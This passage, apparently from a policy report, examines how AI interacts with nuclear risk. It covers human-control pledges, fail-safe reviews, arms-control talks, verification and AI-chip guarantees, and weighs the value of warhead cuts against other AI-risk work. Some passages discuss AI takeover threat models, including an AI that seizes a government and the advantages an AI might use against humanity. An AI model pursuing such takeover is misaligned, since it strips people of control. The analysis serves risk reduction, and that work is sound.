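The treaty has had no direct effect on the number of warheads, because none of its 75 members has any. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026 (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026)). The abolition campaigner Melissa Parke said the conference had still influenced them, citing a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law, but both concern past tests rather than present arsenals. The members called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, a much smaller request than abolition.

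### Pledges of human control

Human control is the only measure on this list that most of the nuclear-armed states say they accept, though the details vary a good deal. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains that a system has a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise its targets. A system with a human "on the loop" can act without that person's approval, but the person can stop it.

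The United States has put a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy is weaker than a ban, and it covers carrying out the decision but not the advice that leads to it. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further in one respect, by forbidding the government to spend money on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

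On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their joint political statement was not a treaty, and it did not define control, set up any way to check it, or cover AI in early warning. In May 2026 the Trump administration made a broader promise, for the United States alone, to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That covers advice, but an officer who reads out an AI-written summary might count as the human in the loop.

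On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, not just the launch decision. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that AI will never initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. The resolution is not binding and does not specify how much oversight is enough.

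According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included Russia and the United States, as well as France, Israel and North Korea (Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). So states that have made their own promises of human control have declined to let the UN define it.

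A second resolution covers military AI in general and contains no specific rule for nuclear weapons. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Russia and the United States opposed this one too (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of this kind (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

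A president could keep every one of these promises while AI chose which satellite images to show, summarised the intelligence and drafted the options. Shanahan (2026), the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, thinks these uses may pose the most serious danger. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he worries less about giving AI authority over the weapons than about AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe. Nuclear pledges usually don't cover the conventional systems that supply much of commanders' information.

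Even the word "control" is disputed. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants China and the United States to agree on a definition, so that they don't use the same words for very different amounts of automation (The Straits Times). Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons dislike any promise that humans will decide whether to use them, because it might seem to approve of humans using them. According to Su and colleagues, an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 left out the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons for this reason.

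The pledges are still worth having. They don't weaken deterrence, unless a state believes that its threat to retaliate depends on automation, and they would make it embarrassing for a government to openly build an automatic launch system. But they mostly rule out something few governments currently want to do.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its nuclear systems for ways in which an error, an intruder or a bad order could lead to a launch, then fixes what it finds. An American review in the early 1990s led the Navy to add coded locks to its missile submarines. The review that the United States began in 2022 is classified, so the public doesn't know whether it led to similar changes.

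Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures in AI models and threats to information security. They also suggest that friendly nuclear powers develop a common review method, much as some have cooperated on locks that need a code. Reviews are the most direct answer to the danger of an unauthorised launch, and could also find weak points in warning systems. They need no treaty and do not weaken deterrence. However, each government assesses its own systems in secret, and reviews would not stop a leader from deciding to launch after receiving accurate information and bad advice.

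### What three organisations recommend

The Arms Control Association proposed the broadest set of policies in a September 2026 editorial. Besides cuts and a move away from prompt retaliation, it recommends a commitment, preferably binding, to human control and a sole-purpose policy. It also calls for technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check. The audits are the most useful addition because they could cover AI used for warning and advice, but nuclear-armed states would have to let outsiders see some of their most secret systems.

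The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. It offers five options for discussion, which the participants did not necessarily endorse:

- Keep AI away from launch authority, and set tight limits on AI that advises decision-makers.
- Test each nuclear use of AI separately, including how people and the AI perform together under false alarms and deliberate deception.
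- Start with safer uses, such as maintenance and finding security flaws, and require a new review before any tool moves closer to decisions.
- Create regular channels through which AI developers, the armed forces and outside experts can share information and report incidents.
- Build up small agreements and shared norms instead of waiting for one large institution.

The second and third options address problems the pledges don't cover. A tool officers first use to sort maintenance records could gradually come to sort warnings without anyone deciding it should. One panellist also defended slowness, because the time diplomats and officials take to talk can calm a crisis.

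In their October 2025 report for SIPRI, Su and colleagues concentrate on steps that rivals might accept soon. They recommend that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI they find most destabilising and agree which nuclear tasks must stay with people. A ban on autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons could come early, since probably none is in service yet. It would have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, or states could avoid it by relabelling their vehicles. They also suggest hotlines for AI incidents, a way to shut down a dangerous AI system, and rules of behaviour modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between Soviet and American ships. Similar rules could limit the use of AI and drones to track missile submarines, which would help protect second-strike forces without changing any arsenal.

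Neither the Federation's five options nor SIPRI's recommendations include a cut in warheads. This suggests that specialists who start from AI look first at software, procedures and the time available for decisions. It does not mean that either group opposes cuts, because both set out to study AI in and around nuclear systems.

### Where numbers matter

Unlike most of the other measures, cutting the number of weapons would reduce deaths if prevention fails. This holds for any route from AI to nuclear war, including ones nobody has thought of. De-alerting could shrink the first salvo, but only deep cuts to the whole stockpile would limit a war in which both sides had weeks to prepare, or one started by an AI that had taken over a government. Deep cuts would also remove the means for a massive nuclear attack on a rival's AI industry. Other measures would do more to prevent an unauthorised launch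 or a response to a false alarm, with less risk to deterrence. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that states carry out each policy.

| Policy | Unauthorised launch | False alarm or deception | Bad advice or a fast conventional war | Fear of a first strike or of losing the AI race | Deaths if war happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower deployed limits | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Depends on which weapons remain | Fewer, mainly in a sudden war |
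| Fewer warheads per missile | Little effect | Helps slightly | Helps slightly | Helps, unless missile defences are strong | Somewhat fewer |
| Retiring silo missiles | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Helps if submarines stay hidden | Somewhat fewer |
| De-alerting | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Could start a race to restore readiness | Fewer in a sudden war only |
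| Ending launch on warning | Little effect | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Worse for states with exposed forces | Little effect |
| No first use or sole purpose | No effect | Little effect | Helps if leaders keep to it | Reassures rivals, but exposes weaker states | Little effect |
| Abolition | Ends the risk from existing weapons | Ends the risk from existing weapons | Ends the risk unless states rearm | Removes the nuclear check on an AI leader | Almost none from nuclear weapons unless states rearm |
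| Human-control pledges | Help somewhat | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Fail-safe reviews | Help a lot | Help somewhat | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |

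## Can the nuclear powers agree on cuts and check them?

No treaty now limits the world's largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START*, the treaty allowed only one five-year extension because its negotiators expected a successor in time, and the two countries had already used that extension in 2021. Talks on a successor began that year, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended them before the two sides had agreed on an agenda (Woolf 2026, *Four options for arms control after New START*).

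In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Woolf finds no sign that the two governments discussed it further. Russia says it will stay within the limits for now, though nothing binds it to do so.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is in trouble too. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised never to build them, and the recognised nuclear powers promised in return to work towards disarmament. Its latest review conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, the third in a row to fail. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the conference could not reach consensus even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

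Meanwhile the arsenals are growing, so even a freeze would be an achievement. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts the number of usable warheads at 9,745 at the start of 2026, up from a low of 9,272 in 2017. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, France has ordered an increase, and neither will publish its numbers any more. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. North Korea has enough material for at least 30 more warheads.

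### The Shenzhen meeting

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first joint meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they promised in a joint statement to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement sets no date, format or target. Putin acknowledged afterwards that its goals were not ambitious and that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level.

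The leaders also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping lead to treaties in 1987 and 1991 that scrapped large numbers of weapons. But endorsing the statement commits a government to very little. The five recognised nuclear powers did so in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

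The three governments remain far apart on numbers. Trump told Fox News that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, but the joint statement contains nothing like this. He also said that "you only need about ten", but that deep cuts were hard for a president to make. On the flight home, he told Reuters that it was difficult "psychologically" to own 4,000 weapons and give up half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

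Xi said the world should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. China has long refused to negotiate over its own arsenal until Russia and the United States reduce theirs towards its level, and in August 2025 a spokesman called three-way disarmament talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left this condition out of his remarks in Shenzhen. China's position may have softened slightly, or Xi may only have been polite as host. Russia's last concrete offer was to keep the New START limits, and it has repeatedly asked for British and French weapons to count as well.

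The nuclear powers have readily broken off earlier talks over disputes that remain unresolved. China met the United States to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia because of the conflict over Ukraine.

### Why three-way cuts are harder

Two countries with similar arsenals can agree on a single limit. If Russia and the United States set a ceiling of 3,000 usable warheads each, Russia would give up 1,400 and the United States 700, and neither would have fewer than the other. China's stockpile is so much smaller that no simple rule suits all three. The table applies four rules to SIPRI's estimates.

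| Rule | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles in January 2026 | 4,400 | 3,700 | 620 |
| Each halves its stockpile | 2,200 | 1,850 | 310 |
| Each removes 500 warheads | 3,900 | 3,200 | 120 |
| Common ceiling of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| The United States removes 2,000 and China freezes | 4,400 | 1,700 | 620 |

Halving every stockpile would leave China with 310 warheads against 1,850 American ones, and a small force is the easiest for an AI-aided first strike to destroy. Removing 500 warheads each would leave China with fewer than Britain. Under a common ceiling of 1,000, Russia and the United States would scrap about three-quarters of their stockpiles while China could build 380 more. Under the exchange that Trump described, the United States would still have nearly three times as many warheads as China, but Russia would have about two and a half times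 as many as the United States. Washington would want Russia to cut too, and Moscow would ask about Britain and France, which have 515 warheads between them.

Some American strategists want a force that can deal with Russia and China at the same time. If the United States insists on an arsenal as large as Russia's and China's combined, and Russia insists on equality with the United States, both can get what they want only if China has no nuclear weapons. This is a problem for governments that plan to destroy their rivals' missiles. It disappears if each country wants only to be sure that some dozens of its warheads would get through, because unequal limits could then be safe for everyone.

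American missile defence also makes smaller arsenals harder to accept, because even a limited shield could stop a significant share of a small force's missiles. In May 2026 China and Russia jointly described the Golden Dome project, a planned multilayer shield, as "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to the South China Morning Post.

### The case for a larger American arsenal

Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argues that the United States should add weapons before it negotiates. Weaver used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on nuclear policy. He writes that when diplomats negotiated New START, China's force was so small that a US arsenal big enough for Russia was also big enough for China. That will stop being true if China reaches about 1,500 warheads by 2035, as the Pentagon projected in 2022. Weaver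 adds that Washington has formally found Russia in violation of nine arms control agreements or commitments since Putin came to power. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed torpedo and a long-range cruise missile that New START did not cover.

He would reopen missile tubes on submarines, return 30 B-52 bombers to the nuclear role, and put more warheads on silo missiles, which could roughly double the number they carry. He thinks this would also give Moscow and Beijing a reason to bargain, since the current American programme only replaces old weapons.

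That last claim has a good precedent. The United States began deploying medium-range missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later it agreed to eliminate them in return for the Soviet Union eliminating its own. Woolf notes that other specialists expect a build-up to bring more competition and deployments instead. China's behaviour so far does not settle the matter, because China has been expanding its arsenal while American numbers have stayed about the same.

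Weaver's case depends on keeping the present strategy, under which each new Chinese silo is another target, but the Pentagon may be moving away from that strategy. Of the possible measures, putting more warheads on silo missiles would increase the dangers from AI the most, because it would make the silos more tempting targets. Putting extra missiles on submarines would increase those dangers much less.

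### What might they agree on instead?

Woolf thinks that formal treaty talks and cuts in deployed weapons are not realistic at present. In a series of briefs from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, she prefers that leaders agree on broad principles while groups of experts work on practical steps such as better hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. The Shenzhen statement is more or less such an agreement, but the expert groups still need members and an agenda. Woolf concedes that neither the agreement nor the expert work would do much in the near term about growing arsenals.

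In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, also published by the Atlantic Council, Albertson (2026) proposes a treaty centred on sharing information. Russia and the United States would exchange data on their total arsenals and let inspectors into warhead stores. The treaty would have no numerical limits, or limits set higher than before. It would last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could leave if China's forces grew too much, and Russia could leave if American missile defences did. Britain, France and the United States would separately invite China and Russia to share information about their holdings.

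Albertson's proposal would tell each government what weapons the other has, which matters more when neither can judge what the other's AI can do. It would not prevent any deaths in a war, since both sides could keep adding warheads. Albertson deliberately leaves out AI because he thinks 15 years of trying to include more countries and technologies and to agree on lower numbers have produced very little.

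Russia and the United States could start without China. The IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, warns that requiring China to take part would probably end any effort at the start. Russia and the United States own 83 percent of the usable warheads, so an agreement between the two could still cover most of the problem.

### What can each side check?

Under New START, the United States and Russia regularly declared their forces, and inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates 1,770 deployed warheads. The declared number is lower mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead and left out the US bombs in Europe. Inspections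 stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Satellites can do some of the checking. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, judges that each side can still count the other's long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence. It expects confidence about the number of deployed warheads to decline over time. Satellite images can show a silo, but not how many warheads the missile inside carries.

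The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that governments help each other monitor their nuclear forces by satellite. Crews would open silo doors when a satellite passed overhead to show whether there was a missile inside. They would mark bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts could tell them apart, and sometimes uncover the top of a missile so that a satellite could count the objects on it. Analysts could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, but they would know the largest number of warheads the missile could be carrying. This would be easier to negotiate than on-site inspections because no foreigner would have to enter a base.

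Satellite monitoring would work much less well for warheads in storage, because a warhead fits in a truck and satellites see only a depot's roof and the traffic around it. Deep cuts would therefore need something like the visits to warhead stores that Albertson describes. Counting errors also matter more as arsenals shrink. SIPRI's and US Strategic Command's estimates of Russia's stockpile differ by about 200 warheads, or about 5 percent of a stockpile of 4,400. If Russia had promised to keep only 300, an uncertainty of 200 would be enough to wreck the agreement.

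Alert status is harder to check than launchers because most of it is invisible from above. A missile that crews can fire in two minutes looks the same as one whose ignition they have blocked by hand, and they could remove the block between two satellite passes. Submarines at sea are even harder to check, since showing a rival that one is on low readiness could reveal its location. The world total for alert warheads is an estimate by outsiders, and the evidence that China now deploys any warheads comes partly from what American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda.

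Forms of de-alerting that take longer to reverse are easier to check. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, putting them back takes several days and requires cranes, guards and convoys, giving satellites many chances to detect it. Spot checks would also help. If a country promised to take the warheads off 400 silo missiles but secretly left them on 40, a rival that could look inside 20 silos of its choosing would catch the cheating almost nine times in ten. The same check would catch cheating on only four missiles, too few to win a war, about one time in five.

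AI could make this kind of monitoring cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that software could find, classify and count bombers in optical and radar images. This would help because nobody has enough analysts to study every picture of every base each day. But a government accused of cheating could respond with AI-generated images or claim that the incriminating ones were fake. Both sides would need to agree in advance on whose satellites to trust and how to authenticate their pictures.

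Monitoring can also conflict with deterrence. Software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty can be used to target them in an attack, so a state that relies on hiding its launchers may refuse to mark them. States could instead count launchers only when they are parked at their bases on agreed days. A rival would then learn how many launchers there were, but not where they would be a week later.

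### Could concern about AI revive the talks?

In November 2026 Perry World House began a project based on the idea that AI diplomacy could help nuclear diplomacy move forward. Governments are worried about military AI and fairly willing to discuss it, while talks about warheads have stalled. The project will look for measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

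The best evidence that the United States and China can agree on AI even when they can't agree on warheads is the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* points out that the two countries' nuclear talks had already stalled by then. Two years later in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both thought guardrails for AI were a good thing.

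Still, that promise required very little sacrifice, far less than giving up 2,000 warheads would. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the promise a valuable first step, but also say that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

Perry World House lists several obstacles to AI agreements: the technology changes quickly, armed forces want to keep their options open while they learn to use it, and private companies build most of it. It considers these obstacles real but often overstated. Armed forces take years to absorb a new tool, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as the models do. Companies also publish some of their testing standards, which negotiators can refer to without exposing military secrets. These arguments are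 fair for rules about testing and human oversight, but less convincing for software that searches for submarines, which a government could improve in secret and use without building anything new.

The bigger difficulty is that AI talks and nuclear talks would have different main parties. China and the United States lead in AI, while Russia and the United States own most of the warheads. Russia has much less to offer or gain in a negotiation about AI, and it has voted against UN resolutions on the subject. Progress in AI talks might therefore help most by slowing the growth of China's arsenal, the smallest of the three. That would still be useful, because this growth is the main American argument against limits with Russia.

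Cold War history gives some support to starting with small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war in 1971 and agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But they were already negotiating those limits in 1971, so the earlier agreement may have been a by-product of the talks more than a cause of their success.

### Could an AI agreement make cuts safe enough to accept?

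A state worried that AI could expose its missiles has a reason to keep more of them, and might accept fewer if a treaty removed that worry. In the simple first-strike model used earlier, limiting an attacker to a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, instead of 99 percent, protects a force as much as making it five times larger.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes technology that might one day support such an agreement. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would record what the chip did and could prove certain facts about that activity to outsiders without revealing the owner's secrets. It might prove, for example, that nobody had used the chip to train a model above an agreed size. It could also block forbidden uses.

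Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of guarantee. Under a "balance of power" guarantee, the leading states would hold back or share their AI so that none got too far ahead, perhaps by capping computing power or giving rivals a veto over the largest training runs. Under a "sovereignty" guarantee, a state could keep its lead but would promise not to threaten others' independence, and in particular not to develop technology that undermined their nuclear deterrents. They do not extend the argument to warhead cuts, but cuts would need the second kind of guarantee.

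Limits on technologies that threaten nuclear forces would also be very hard to verify. A treaty could restrict known threats such as advanced missile defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1972. But AI might later find a new way to locate or disable nuclear weapons. To rule that out, inspectors would have to watch a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this may be more plausible than it sounds if AI systems running on monitored chips eventually do most of the research, though it would still be intrusive.

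The chips would need protection from tampering. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply and testers took apart one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 compromised chips, they would almost certainly find one. Testing would therefore be good at exposing cheating that requires a huge number of chips, but poor at preventing the theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised chip might be enough. Older chips without the processor would also need tracking for years.

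States that are behind in AI might reject a sovereignty guarantee even if they could check it. By the time a new threat to their weapons appeared, the leader would be so far ahead in technology and wealth that the other states would have little power to renegotiate. They would do better to demand a balance of power early, while they could still bargain, whereas the leader would prefer the guarantee. Aarne and Petrie call both ideas radical and speculative, and neither is a sound basis for scrapping weapons now. A ban on particular, visible equipment, such as large networks of submarine-tracking drones, looks more achievable, though a government building Golden Dome is unlikely to want such limits.

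### One negotiation or two?

Negotiating over warheads, AI and missile defence together makes sense if each side wants something different. The United States wants China to stop adding warheads, while China wants to be confident that American AI and missile defences will not make its warheads useless. In talks about warheads alone, the United States has little to offer China except cuts of its own, which Trump says are hard to make. In combined talks, it could also offer restraint in AI-aided tracking or missile defence.

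Combining the AI and nuclear negotiations could let the harder issue hold up the easier one. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agreement has a 40 percent chance of success and a nuclear agreement has a 10 percent chance. If the governments insist on both or neither, the chance of getting any agreement is at most 10 percent, unless combining the talks allows trades that would be impossible in separate ones. Combined talks would also be easier to break off. An arms sale to Taiwan stopped the nuclear talks in 2024, and a similar sale during combined talks would stop the AI negotiations as well.

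Reagan and Gorbachev tried the combined approach at Reykjavik in October 1986. They discussed eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defence. Four months later, Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, and the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating those missiles before the end of 1987.

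## Is this a good use of effort compared with other work on AI risk?

Someone who wants to lower the risk from AI could work on cutting nuclear arsenals, making AI systems safer, monitoring them, or persuading governments to slow their development. Cutting arsenals can help only with the part of AI risk that involves nuclear weapons, so its value depends heavily on how big that part is.

### How much of AI risk involves nuclear weapons?

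Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is *P*, a share *s* of this risk involves nuclear weapons, and cutting arsenals would remove a fraction *f* of that share. The cut would then lower the risk by *P* × *s* × *f*, if a catastrophe with half as many deaths counts as half a catastrophe.

The table uses invented numbers, with *P* at 10 percent. It assumes that a modest cut, such as from 12,000 warheads to 9,000, removes 2 percent of the nuclear share, and that a deep cut to a few hundred warheads per country removes 40 percent. The deep cut doesn't remove more because it would do little to stop an AI from threatening a single city.

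| Nuclear share of AI risk | Risk through nuclear weapons | Modest cut removes | Deep cut removes | Deep cut as a part of all AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.004 points | 0.08 points | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.4 points | 4% |
| 30% | 3 points | 0.06 points | 1.2 points | 12% |
| 80% | 8 points | 0.16 points | 3.2 points | 32% |

If the same effort, spent on AI safety research, lowered total AI risk by 5 percent, the research would reduce AI risk more than the deep cut only if the nuclear share was below 12.5 percent (5 ÷ 40). It would reduce AI risk more than the modest cut whatever the share.

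Advocates and sceptics of cuts probably disagree most about the nuclear share. They may also disagree about *P*, but *P* multiplies the value of both options, so it can't change which one is better. The share could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to most of the total, and the value of a deep cut varies by a factor of 40 over that range.

People disagree about how much of AI risk depends on nuclear weapons partly because they count different things. Counting only catastrophes in which warheads explode gives a lower share than also counting extortion, or a coup that other countries dare not reverse because the new rulers have nuclear weapons. A workable definition of this share is the part of AI risk that would disappear if nuclear weapons did not exist.

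People who fear an AI takeover may have reason to choose a low share. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures on this danger in Toronto in November 2026. The introduction to Christiano (2026), published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as the advantages an AI might have over humanity. It does not list existing nuclear weapons. An AI with all those advantages could probably take over without nuclear weapons, and it would lose a great deal from a nuclear war until it could run an economy by itself.

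The nuclear share of AI risk looks larger to someone who worries about more ordinary AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) contrasts two views. In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable and does harm mainly through fallible institutions. In the "autonomous power" view, people may lose control of superhuman systems. Nuclear command is one of those fallible institutions. So, to use invented numbers, someone with the first view might put the total AI risk at 1 percent and the nuclear share of it at 50 percent, while someone with the second might put them at 15 percent and 3 percent. The risk through nuclear weapons is then almost the same for both, at 0.5 and 0.45 percentage points. But the first person should rank nuclear work near the top, while the second has 14.55 points of other AI risk to work on.

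The 15 percent figure is Christiano's September 2026 estimate of the probability of a catastrophic loss of control within three years, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. He put the probability within one year at 4 percent and described both figures as personal judgments.

The side effects of cuts also matter more if the nuclear share of AI risk is low. Cuts could raise the rest of the risk by weakening the nuclear check on whoever leads in AI. If the nuclear share is 2 percent, the deep cut removes 0.8 percent of all AI risk, and a rise of about 0.8 percent in the rest would cancel that gain. If the share is 30 percent, the rest would have to rise by about 17 percent.

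### Would cuts arrive in time?

The main treaties that reduced Russian and American nuclear forces took about nine years or more from the first talks to the last reduction.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | Reductions complete | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles (INF) | November 1981 | December 1987 | May 1991 | 9½ years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 2001 | 19½ years |
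| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2018 | 9 years |

Diplomats negotiated New START in under a year, but it gave the United States and Russia seven years to make the cuts. START I took nine years to negotiate, and then the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed it for three more. If talks on a new treaty began in January 2027 and went as fast as New START, the reductions would be complete in late 2035. At the pace of START I, they would be complete in 2046. Both treaties set limits far above a few hundred warheads.

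Many AI researchers expect the danger well before then. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He declined to give a precise probability, but said a takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as fast as they could. He hopes the odds are much better than that because he doesn't expect developers to go that fast. He also sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

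Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts the arrival of AGI rather than a disaster. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive by 2028 (CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*). He expects full AGI, which would cover even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). If minimal AGI arrived at the start of 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

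These forecasts can change quickly. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). An estimate that changes this much in ten months isn't very precise, but a treaty that takes nine years would be late even if AGI arrives several years later than he expects.

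Delay can change which policy is best. Suppose the danger is the same in each of the next ten years and a deep cut takes effect after nine. The cut then prevents only a tenth of the harm it would have prevented from the start. If the nuclear share of AI risk is 30 percent, the cut's benefit falls from 12 percent of all AI risk to 1.2 percent. An order to end launch on warning might remove only a fifth of the nuclear share, but if it took effect after six months, it would remove 5.7 percent of all AI risk (30% × 20% × 95%). In practice a treaty's cuts would take effect gradually, which would help, but the talks could also fail.

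Governments have made other changes much faster. American bombers came off alert within about a day of President Bush's announcement in September 1991. By the following July, the United States had withdrawn its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons from around the world. A president could end launch on warning in a few months, including time to rewrite the war plans. Moving warheads into storage might take weeks or months. A fail-safe review is slower, but the latest American one took less than four years. Leaders can pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control at a single summit.

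Most of these measures are also quick to undo, and a government frightened by a rival's AI might undo them. Dismantled missiles and filled-in silos take longer to replace.

A slow treaty could still be useful if AI advances more slowly than these people expect. Christiano places much of the risk beyond the next year. If advanced AI arrives without a catastrophe, nuclear weapons will still exist and new AI systems will still be appearing for years afterwards. It therefore makes sense to start with the quick measures and let treaty talks continue meanwhile, as long as the talks don't delay anything.

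### Is nuclear work short of money?

The proposal came from a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that closed in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, FTX, went bankrupt in November. One of the fund's largest grants had been partly for nuclear work, according to *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 guide for donors from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving.

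The field was already losing its largest private funder, the MacArthur Foundation, which gave $100 million to nuclear work between 2015 and 2020, then a final $30 million between 2021 and 2023 (MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*). *Research project idea* (MichaelA, 2023) lists eight foundations that had reportedly left or cut back, though MichaelA had confirmed this only for MacArthur and the Hewlett Foundation.

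Estimates of how much funding the field lost when MacArthur left vary. Founders Pledge calculates that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the $47 million a year that philanthropists spent on nuclear security, and that its departure left about $30 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says MacArthur provided roughly half of the total. But in June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put the gap at only about $5 million a year, because new funders were arriving.

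Some of the money has since come back. The funding consortium that Carnegie Corporation announced in 2025 received nearly 500 applications for its first round and chose 12, worth $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Money was clearly scarcer than people willing to do the work, though many of the rejected projects may have been weak. A second round offers up to $1 million per project, with decisions due around the end of 2026 (Global Challenges Foundation, *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*, 2026).

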